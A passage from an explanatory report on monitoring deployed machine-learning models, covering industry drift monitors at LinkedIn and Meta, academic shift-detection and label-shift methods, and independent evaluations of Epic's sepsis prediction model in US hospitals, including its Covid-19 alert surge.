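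GATE also helped diagnose a sharp drop in one model's performance that nobody had been able to explain after several days. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most of them had at least one unusual statistic. An engineer saw that many features in the group GATE ranked as most abnormal concerned audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

### How precise the alarms were

Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall is the share of real problems caught. The two companies tested their systems differently.

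| | AlerTiger at LinkedIn | GATE at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Over 1,000 models with more than 10,000 daily figures | Two Instagram datasets, each with a month of data and at least 20,000 features |
| What counts as a problem | A model's owners saw something worrying or acted on it | A model's error rose, its probabilities became unreliable, or clicks fell |
| Problems in the data | 18 | About 5 to 10 bad days in one dataset and 14 to 19 in the other, depending on how severe a problem had to be |
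| Recall | 100%, or 94% with all filters | At least 90%, set in advance |
| Precision | 47%, or 50% with all filters | 2.9 times that of an earlier method in one dataset and 1.3 times in the other |

LinkedIn's percentages are based on only 18 real problems. If AlerTiger caught all 18 with a precision of 47%, it raised about 38 alarms, of which 20 were false. With all the filters it raised about 34, of which 17 were false, so the filters removed about three false alarms but also missed one real problem. ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, also raised about 38 alarms and caught 17 problems, one fewer than AlerTiger without the filters, but it needed 88 minutes of computing compared with AlerTiger's 35.

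Still, only 0.14% of the days in LinkedIn's data were abnormal, so an alarm that is right half the time is far better than chance. The perfect recall is less impressive, because the test counts only faults that owners noticed, and AlerTiger could have missed others without lowering its score.

The Meta study measured precision at the setting where each method caught at least 90% of the bad days. With only five bad days, a method had to catch all five to reach 90%, so its precision depended on the bad day that looked most normal. In the dataset with more failures, 44% to 59% of days were bad. A program that raised an alarm every day would have been right about half the time, so GATE had little room to do better. Shankar and colleagues found that an older method could be preferable for systems that fail so often. They also found that GATE's alarms seemed random during its first week, when it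 had too few earlier days for comparison.

These results don't show which company's system is better. A false alarm at LinkedIn means somebody has to read an email and perhaps investigate, while one at Meta can also keep a good new model out of use.

### What the companies released

Google released its data checks as a free library in September 2018, which Mewald and Polyzotis (2018) announced in *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation*. The library's licence allows commercial use. New versions were still appearing years later. The Python software index piwheels dates version 1.17.0 to June 2025 in its entry *tensorflow-data-validation*, and by August 2026 depscope's entry of the same name listed version 1.21.0 and about 18,000 downloads a week.

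LinkedIn published much less of its system. Its project page, *AlerTiger*, offers the code for the two networks and a program that generates artificial practice data, under a licence that forbids commercial use. LinkedIn did not release the labelled anomalies from its teams or its platform for collecting the daily figures. In July 2024, almost a year after the research paper appeared, the page still carried a note that a link to it would be added "once the paper is published".

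The public version of GATE comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where Shankar was a researcher when she interned at Meta. According to UC Berkeley EPIC Lab's *gate-drift*, this version differs slightly from the one built at Meta. It is free, including for commercial use, but few people seem to have adopted it. In May 2024 its record in a software directory, Ecosyste.ms' *gate-drift*, showed 52 downloads in the previous month and no new version for about a year. The Instagram data stayed inside Meta, and for privacy and legal reasons Shankar and colleagues could not describe its features.

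An organisation that installs one of these tools still has to supply the data that the company behind it already had. Suppose a supplier runs the model for the agency with 300 applications a month. To repeat Google Play's comparison, the agency would need a log of the features the model received in live use, which the supplier may not keep or share. With about ten applications a day, a single application changes a share of the day's total by ten percentage points, as much as the shift in the bank's shop payments, so the agency would have to compare whole months and would learn about faults later. To use Meta's method as described, it would also need to know which earlier days were bad, which is difficult when correct answers take months to arrive.

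Computing power is a smaller obstacle. LinkedIn trained AlerTiger on 200 time series, each a year long, in 11 minutes on a 2019 laptop. But people have to label the anomalies it learns from, maintain the data pipelines and respond to the alerts. The AlerTiger paper, which has seven authors, thanks 18 other colleagues by name for work on the infrastructure alone.

Many companies also seem dissatisfied with the available software. In a survey that Leest and colleagues cite, 77% of respondents said they had no monitoring tools or had built their own. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and found a shortage of automated tools that users can adapt to their needs.

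A small organisation may not need the most elaborate parts of these systems, because those parts solve problems that come with having thousands of features. A model with 30 features, tested daily at the same 1% rate, produces about two false alarms a week, which one person could check. Shankar and colleagues suggest that for systems with few features, a simple, fast check for falling completeness may be better than GATE. An agency that had the logs could write such a check in an afternoon.

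## Academic tests for detecting change without labels

LinkedIn and Meta tested their monitors against real failures. University researchers seldom have records of such failures, so they have mostly worked on a more general problem. Given old data with known correct answers (labels) and new data without them, they try to determine whether the data has changed and whether the change has made the model perform worse. Statistical tests detect large changes well. A few dozen labels from the new data are often enough to show whether a change has hurt performance, while unlabelled data can show this only under assumptions that may be false.

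### Comparing old data with new

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting change in images using two-sample tests, which calculate how often two samples from the same source would differ at least as much as the observed samples do. These tests work well for a single number, but even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Rabanser and colleagues therefore reduced each image to fewer numbers, tested each of those, and corrected for the number of tests.

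Their main test was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a version of which Shankar and colleagues tried at Meta. Imagine a clinic whose model reads chest X-rays and gives each patient a pneumonia score between 0 and 1. Last year 60% of the scores were below 0.3, but this month only 45% are, a gap of 15 percentage points. The test looks for the score at which this gap is largest:

D = max |F₀(s) − F₁(s)|

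Here F₀(s) is the share of old scores at or below s, and F₁(s) is the share of new ones. If the gap is largest at a score of 0.3, D is 0.15. With 10,000 old scores and 100 new ones, chance alone produces a D above about 0.14 only 5% of the time, so a clinic that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the scores have changed.

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. Ten independent tests at 5% each have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each of the ten gets 0.5%. D then has to exceed about 0.17, so the clinic's gap of 0.15 no longer counts as a change. If the clinic tested 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a small black-and-white image, D would have to exceed about 0.23. Reducing each image to fewer numbers before testing therefore makes smaller changes detectable, as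 long as those numbers still reflect the change.

Rabanser and colleagues tried several reductions. Principal components analysis finds the combinations of pixels that vary most, and they kept 32 of these. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images, also produced 32 numbers. They also ran the images through an ordinary classifier and tested the ten probabilities it produced, one for each kind of image it can recognise. Finally, they trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, much as the Feedzai monitor does after an alarm. If this classifier does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two sets differ.

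### What the tests detected

The main experiments used two public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Rabanser and colleagues changed the test images by adding random noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, by removing images of one class, or by making tiny alterations designed to fool the classifier. They varied the strength of the changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or all of the images. Each detector received between 10 and 10,000 new images, and the researchers repeated every experiment on five random splits of the data.

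The table shows the share of simulated changes that some of the methods detected.

| What the test examined | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's ten probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Every pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's chosen class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
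| A second classifier, old against new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's probabilities were the best choice overall. An organisation that runs a classifier already has them, so it needs no extra model. Rabanser and colleagues also tried a test that compares all the numbers at once, which avoids the Bonferroni correction, and were surprised that it did no better.

The averages combine detection rates that varied widely by type of change. Using the classifier's probabilities, the test detected 54% of large changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones. It detected the removal of images from one class 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. If these results also held for forms, the agency with 300 applications a month would detect most large changes within a month and miss most small ones.

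Some of the changes the tests detected did no harm. MNIST comes divided into training and test images, supposedly at random, but the test found a difference between the two sets. Rabanser and colleagues traced it to the digit six, which leans slightly to the right in the training images. In another dataset, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The test detected this, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs.

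To find out whether a change is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label the images that the second classifier rates most likely to be new, then checking the model's answers against those labels. In their experiments this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 images. But these images aren't a random sample, so a model might fail on all of them and still do well overall if they make up a small part of its input.

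### Correcting for label shift

A model's outputs can show how common each correct answer has become, under an assumption called label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model trained in August that flags 0.1% of patients as having pneumonia, then flags 5% in January. Label shift here means that pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray as before.

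Suppose the imaginary clinic's model catches 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 17% of all patients, because 0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 17%. In January it flags 24%. Under label shift the rates of 80% and 10% haven't changed, because they depend only on what the X-rays of ill and healthy patients look like. If q is the new share of patients with pneumonia, then:

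0.24 = 0.80q + 0.10(1 − q)

q = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

The clinic concludes that pneumonia has doubled, from 10% of patients to 20%. For a model with many classes, the same calculation becomes a system of equations, m = Cq. Here m lists how often the model now gives each answer, and q lists how common each class really is. C is the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer to cases of each class. The clinic measures C on old data and solves for q.

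The model can be inaccurate, but it has to distinguish the classes. If it flagged ill and healthy patients equally often, the clinic would have to divide by zero. A weak model also magnifies sampling errors. Dividing by 0.70 turns an error of one percentage point in the flagged share into an error of 1.4 points in q. If the model caught only 30% of cases, the clinic would divide by 0.20 and the error in q would be five points.

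The clinic can then retrain the model on its old data with new weights, counting each patient with pneumonia twice (0.20/0.10) and each of the others about 0.89 times (0.80/0.90). In Lipton and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, their method detected a simulated label shift almost as well as a test that used the correct answers. They warn that correcting a model when nothing has shifted might damage it, and suggest correcting it only after a test has detected a shift.

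### Two explanations for the same rise

Now suppose that pneumonia is as common as before, but the clinic's new X-ray machine produces images with stronger contrast. The model still catches 80% of cases, but it now flags 17.8% of patients without pneumonia instead of 10%, so it again flags 24% of all patients. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 patients.

| | Before | More pneumonia | New machine |
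|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 80 | 160 |
| All flags | 170 | 240 | 240 |
| Precision | 47% | 67% | 33% |

The model's precision has either risen by 20 percentage points or fallen by 14, and the number of flags is the same either way. In both cases, the label-shift calculation estimates that 20% of patients are ill, which is twice the true figure if the machine caused the change. In that case, a model retrained with the new weights would flag even more healthy patients. Collecting more X-rays wouldn't show which explanation is right, because even a million would only give a more precise estimate of the share flagged, 24%.

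To tell the two explanations apart, the clinic could check 50 flagged patients chosen at random. About 33 would have pneumonia if the disease had spread, and about 17 if the machine were at fault. Going by the majority would give the wrong explanation less than 1% of the time. The clinic would still know little about the cases the model misses. Before the change, about 2.4% of unflagged patients had pneumonia, so checking 50 of them would find only one or two with the disease.

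The X-rays contain more information than the flags. Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the label-shift assumption. Here, it would mean weighting the old X-rays so that 20% of them show pneumonia, then testing whether they look like the new ones. If the machine had changed the contrast, the two sets would probably look different. But passing the check would not prove the assumption true.

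Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved the general result behind this example in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose someone knows the old data perfectly, including the correct answers, and the exact distribution of the new inputs. They can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if their assumptions allow just one P₁(Y | X), the relation between inputs and correct answers in the new data. If their assumptions allow two, both fit everything they know, and some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. Measuring accuracy without labels is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

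Assuming either covariate shift or label shift leaves only one possible answer, but the two answers differ. If the clinic assumes covariate shift, so that a flagged patient is as likely to have pneumonia as before, its precision is still 47%, whereas under label shift it is 67%. Garg and colleagues construct a similar case in which the same inputs fit both kinds of shift but every classifier's error rate differs between them, so a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one shift is wrong under the other.

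Tests on the inputs can also miss a harmful change. In an experiment in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on its three most influential features detected no change. Another measure, applied to all 22 features, raised occasional alarms, but it had also raised them before the drift began.

### Looking only for harmful change

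Researchers have responded by building detectors that work when a stated assumption holds. Garg and colleagues estimate a model's error rate from its confidence. If the model is wrong on 10% of old cases, they find the confidence level that 10% of old cases fall below. If 16% of new cases fall below that level, they estimate a 16% error rate on new cases. On public image and language datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method depends on confidence falling as errors rise, and a model can be confidently wrong about images from a new machine. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which presents another confidence-based method, recommends checking a small labelled sample when the shift is severe.

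*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method developed in Toronto that looks for disagreement between models instead. Training data usually leaves some questions open, so many slightly different models fit it about equally well. If those models make the same prediction for a new patient, the training data probably determines the answer, but if their predictions differ, the deployed model's prediction may be a guess.

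D3M generates many variants of the deployed model by changing its last layer. For a batch of old cases, it calculates how often each variant disagrees with the deployed model and records the highest rate. It repeats this for many batches to establish what is normal. Once the model is in use, D3M does the same with each batch of new cases, and raises an alarm if the highest rate is above, say, 90% of the recorded ones. Unlike some similar methods, it doesn't need the training data at this stage, which matters when that data consists of medical records.

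The method's mathematical guarantees hold only if the correct answer for any given input hasn't changed, so they don't cover concept drift. For example, if thieves started to make small grocery purchases, the old models would all misclassify those purchases as genuine.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where models were known to do worse on the new data. On images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals, it raised an alarm 89% of the time with 10 images and 99% of the time with 50. On heart-disease records, the rates were 38% with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and they varied widely between runs. Detectron, an older method that needs the training data, detected the change in the heart records 82% of the time with 50 patients. The researchers acknowledge that D3M's results are noisier.

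Another test of D3M used hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. When trained on patients from before 2018, the model did almost as well on later patients, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When trained on patients aged 18 to 52, it did clearly worse on data that included other age groups, and D3M and the other methods all detected the decline. The low alarm rate on later patients is the more useful result, since staff soon ignore a monitor that reacts to every harmless change.

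Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, replace the assumption about the shift with a few labels. A helper model guesses the correct answers for many unlabelled cases, and a small labelled sample shows how far its guesses mislead. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is:

E = G + (T − H)

G is the deployed model's error rate on the unlabelled cases, measured against the helper's guesses. T is the model's true error rate on the labelled cases, and H is its error rate on the same cases measured against the guesses. If G is 12%, T is 15% and H is 10%, the guesses understate the error rate on the labelled cases by five percentage points. Adding those five points to G gives an estimated error rate of 17%. A poor helper makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

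In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images. Each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised none during the experiment. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the alarm came sooner with a better helper, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest.

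The method limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole period, whatever kind of shift occurs. The main experiments used a limit of 25%. But the method needs labels from a random sample of current cases, and the labels that arrive quickly in fraud detection don't come from one. It also tracks the average error since release, so a long period of low error can hide a new fault. If the tolerance is two percentage points and the error rises by ten points after a year of normal operation, the average takes about three months to pass the limit, even with perfect measurements.

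### What simulated shifts leave out

Rabanser and colleagues created every shift they tested, so they knew what had changed. A rotated image might represent a tilted camera, but none of their simulations resembled the faults that practitioners in the focus groups met most often: a failed data feed, a feature filled with default values, or a new software version on half of the servers. A detector succeeds in such an experiment once it detects the change, but an engineer still has to find the cause.

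The experiments also ran each test once, on separate images, whereas a monitor runs every day. With a 5% risk of a false alarm each day, it would raise about 18 a year. Data from successive days also resemble each other, a problem Rabanser and colleagues left to later work.

Much of the wider evidence has similar limits. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 24 of the 78 monitoring approaches and tools had only offline or controlled evaluations. None of the 94 sources in the review described monitoring a whole system, from the data feeds to the application that uses the model's answers. A monitor that covers only the model can't show that a fault began in a data feed.

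### Adding information from outside the model

In a survey of monitoring research, Leest and colleagues argue that monitors need context, meaning any information beyond the model's inputs, outputs and correct answers. They classify context by whether it concerns the outside world or the technical infrastructure, and by whether it describes the current state of that part of the system, its connections to other parts, or rules for how it should behave. They also record whether the information is in a formal model that a program can use or in informal notes. Across 94 studies, they found 20 recurring combinations of these categories.

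For the clinic, the number of flu cases in the city describes the current state of the outside world, a list of which machine produced each X-ray describes a connection in the infrastructure, and a permitted range of brightness is a rule. With the list, the clinic could narrow down the cause without labels by counting flags separately for each machine. If flags had risen only for patients X-rayed on the new machine, an outbreak would be an unlikely explanation, unless the clinic sent its sickest patients to that machine.

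Many organisations already use context informally. An engineer might set an alarm for when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. The reasons for such a rule are often recorded only in chat messages or personal notes, so other teams can't reuse it. The survey organises what researchers have tried, but it doesn't measure how much time context saves engineers looking for a fault.

Some of the same researchers have since tested part of the idea in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), using data from a music-streaming service, where a model predicts which users will let their subscriptions lapse. Users who listen less are more likely to leave. But a user's recorded activity also falls to zero if the software fails to match the user to their listening history. In both cases the model's input shows an inactive user,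 although in the second nothing about the user has changed.

The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. One standard method assumes that the users have changed, and another assumes that only the recording has changed. The table shows how far, on average, the estimates were from the true score.

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the users changed | Assuming the recording changed |
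|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore use logs that show, for example, whether the software found each user's records and how old those records were. They take old data with known answers and introduce the same faults that the logs show, to the same extent. They give more weight to the users in the old data who most resemble current users, based only on features the faults didn't affect. They then run the model on this data and compare its predictions with the known answers. To estimate how much repairing one fault would help, they repeat the calculation without that fault.

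The combined method usually gave the best estimates. In the streaming data with missing values, its estimate of the F1 score was off by an average of 0.07, compared with 0.11 for assuming that nothing had changed. The researchers also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring, with five faults and labels that arrived after 37 days. In week six, the largest change in the data occurred because the software failed to find many users' profiles, but repairing this would hardly have improved the predictions. A fault in how the software classified payment methods mattered more.

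The method needs logs that many organisations don't keep, and the researchers tested it under favourable conditions. The faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the researchers assumed that engineers had identified every one correctly. In the 12-week simulation, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week eight that the simulated faults hadn't caused. The share of users who left had almost doubled since the week before, and Leest and colleagues did not establish why.

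## A sepsis warning model in American hospitals

Leest and colleagues could replay faults on old data because they had the model, its logs and the correct answers. Hospitals often buy models from suppliers, and their doctors may disagree about the correct answer. The best-documented case is a model that warns staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Sepsis is hard to recognise early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour's delay in treatment.

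Epic Systems makes the model and includes it in its electronic health record software, which more than half of US hospitals use. A hospital could therefore turn the model on without employing anyone who knew how to build or test one.

### What the hospitals bought

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about a patient, such as an order for antibiotics, by a fixed weight and converts the total into a risk score. The software recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic recommends a range of thresholds.

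According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic said that a hospital's administrators can see the whole formula and its inputs, and that a customer website gives accuracy figures and information about the training. Epic did not list the training records among the things customers can see. A hospital could work out why a patient had a certain score, but it had to trust Epic's accuracy figures or test the model on its own patients.

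### The test at Michigan Medicine

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had a licence for the model. Karandeep Singh, who chaired its committee on machine learning, became curious about products whose sellers disclosed little about how well they worked. He and his colleagues published what they described as the first independent test of the sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers identified sepsis using a federal surveillance definition and diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure.

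At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the results were as follows. The paper's totals imply the remaining counts.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. (Healthcare Innovation reports 15, which doesn't fit the study's counts.) If staff had responded to every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, the number of examinations for each true case would have been 109.

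The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 at Michigan.

Doctors still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed. The model was potentially most useful for patients whose antibiotics came late, and it flagged 183 of them. If the other 40% of the missed patients, about 680 people, also got antibiotics late, the model flagged 21% of all late-treated patients. It flagged 17% of the patients who never had sepsis. This comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because patients without sepsis could set off an alert at any time during their stay, but it suggests that the alerts added very little to what doctors already knew.

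### Why Epic's figures were higher

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis rather than to a mistake in its calculations. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary between hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on such labels learns to predict when doctors will suspect sepsis, and it can't learn much about the cases they overlook.

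Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would spare doctors and nurses false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have caught fewer than the 33% of cases that the model caught, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's other argument was stronger. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. To find each one, staff would have had to check 38 patients with alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and what else the nurses would have been doing.

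Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths are closer than AUC to what hospitals care about, but other improvements in care could also explain the reduction.

Statistical tests that compare old data with new would not have detected this problem, because the model could have performed just as badly on its first day, without any change in the data. A hospital could discover the problem only by deciding what counted as a correct answer and checking the model's scores against those answers for its own patients.

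The cut-off time for counting the model's scores matters just as much. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that compared several cut-offs. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports that the AUC could be as high as 0.87. It was 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, with only those from before the first sign of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. The likely explanation is that an order for antibiotics or a blood test enters the record and raises the score, so the score reflects what the doctor already suspects.

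### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022, replacing the fixed formula with decision trees that each hospital can train on its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ failure with a suspected infection. Epic points out in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition didn't exist when the company developed the first model.

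In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found that the new one performed better. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Measured against the moment when doctors first seemed to suspect sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so its predictions don't just reflect what doctors already suspected. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The figure was lowest at Michigan, where doctors would have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one true case. That ratio was the same in 2021, but the new version found many more of the cases.

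The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Both places have to ignore scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, because Epic found those scores unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour, and the study excluded them. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%.

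By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original, which independent studies had been criticising for four years.

### Covid-19 and the decision to switch it off

Michigan Medicine paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, more than a year before its researchers published their test. Nurses had reported that there were too many alerts, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the pause to false alerts. They say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. A fever that had once pointed to a bacterial infection might now be due to the virus.

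Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, counting at most one per patient per day. The table shows daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
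| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the number of alerts, but the reason for the increase is less clear. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients. If none of those missing patients would have set off an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients, which would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have another explanation. Covid-19 patients may have set off false alarms, or they may have been as ill as their scores suggested. More than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave went to intensive care or died.

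To choose between these explanations, somebody would have had to read the records of a sample of patients with alerts and decide which of them had sepsis, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. The committee could act without knowing which explanation was right, because even accurate alerts might have been unhelpful. The alerts send staff through procedures that hospitals designed for bacterial sepsis, and a virus doesn't respond to them.

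The committee had few other options. The first version had fixed weights, so Michigan couldn't retrain it, and there was no earlier version to return to. Michigan could raise the threshold or turn the alerts off. It later turned the alerts back on and used the original model until it installed the second version.

Tracking the share of patients with an alert might have given an earlier warning than the nurses did, and it doesn't require knowing which patients had sepsis. Across the 24 hospitals, that share had stayed at 9% or 10% for two months, then reached 15% in the second week after the first case. The share varied more at individual hospitals than across the group, especially at small ones, so a small hospital would have had more trouble telling a real rise from normal weekly variation.

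Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital committee watch the model's inputs, outputs and accuracy, and that clinicians report predictions that don't fit their own judgement. The committee should reply so that clinicians know somebody has read their reports. Their checklist includes changes less dramatic than a pandemic that can affect a model. A routine update of the health-record software can change the meaning of a field. With a more sensitive blood test, a result that once signalled danger can become ordinary. Higher payments for treating sepsis have led hospitals to record more of it, which would alter the labels of any model that learns from billing codes.

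### When a good alert makes the model look bad

Stripe never learns what would have happened to a payment it blocked. Hospitals have a similar problem. A useful alert leads to treatment, and if the treatment prevents the outcome the model predicted, the alert counts as a false alarm.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents 40 of the 80 from deteriorating.

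| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If staff treat every flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 50% | 25% |
| Recall | 80% | 67% |

The model hasn't changed, and it has kept 40 people from getting worse, but a monitor would show that its precision had halved. With a more effective treatment, the measured precision would fall further. The figures for patients without alerts stay the same, since nobody treated them differently.

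Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that adds the prevented cases back. They estimate how much the treatment reduces a patient's risk, and multiply this by the share of patients who receive it. The difference between the results before and after the model's introduction is the share of all patients whom the model has saved:

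prevented = (effect × share treated)after − (effect × share treated)before

In the example, treatment lowers the average flagged patient's risk from 50% to 25%. If nobody received it before the model was in use, the share prevented is 0.25 × 0.16 − 0 = 0.04, or 40 patients in 1,000. Adding these to the 40 flagged patients who did deteriorate gives 80 out of 160 flagged patients, the true precision of 50%.

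In the researchers' simulations, observed precision was off by about 65% when the alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. But the correction needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors treat sicker patients more often, which can make a helpful treatment appear harmful, and no test can prove that the analyst has allowed for every such difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet work for a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

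A hospital could avoid the calculation by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients, much as Stripe let some suspicious payments through. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify ethically once the alerts are part of normal care.

Sepsis alerts can also distort the figures in the opposite direction. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor has ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so untreated patients were never counted as cases. An alert may prompt those orders, which help to make the patient a confirmed case. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the new model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the model, which suggests that the effect was small.

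In the worst case, a model harms patients and its accuracy still looks good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it, although they would have benefited most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC rises. A hospital therefore has to track patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. But deaths and treatment delays also change with the seasons and with other reforms, so these figures alone can't show whether a model is working.

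### How many hospitals check

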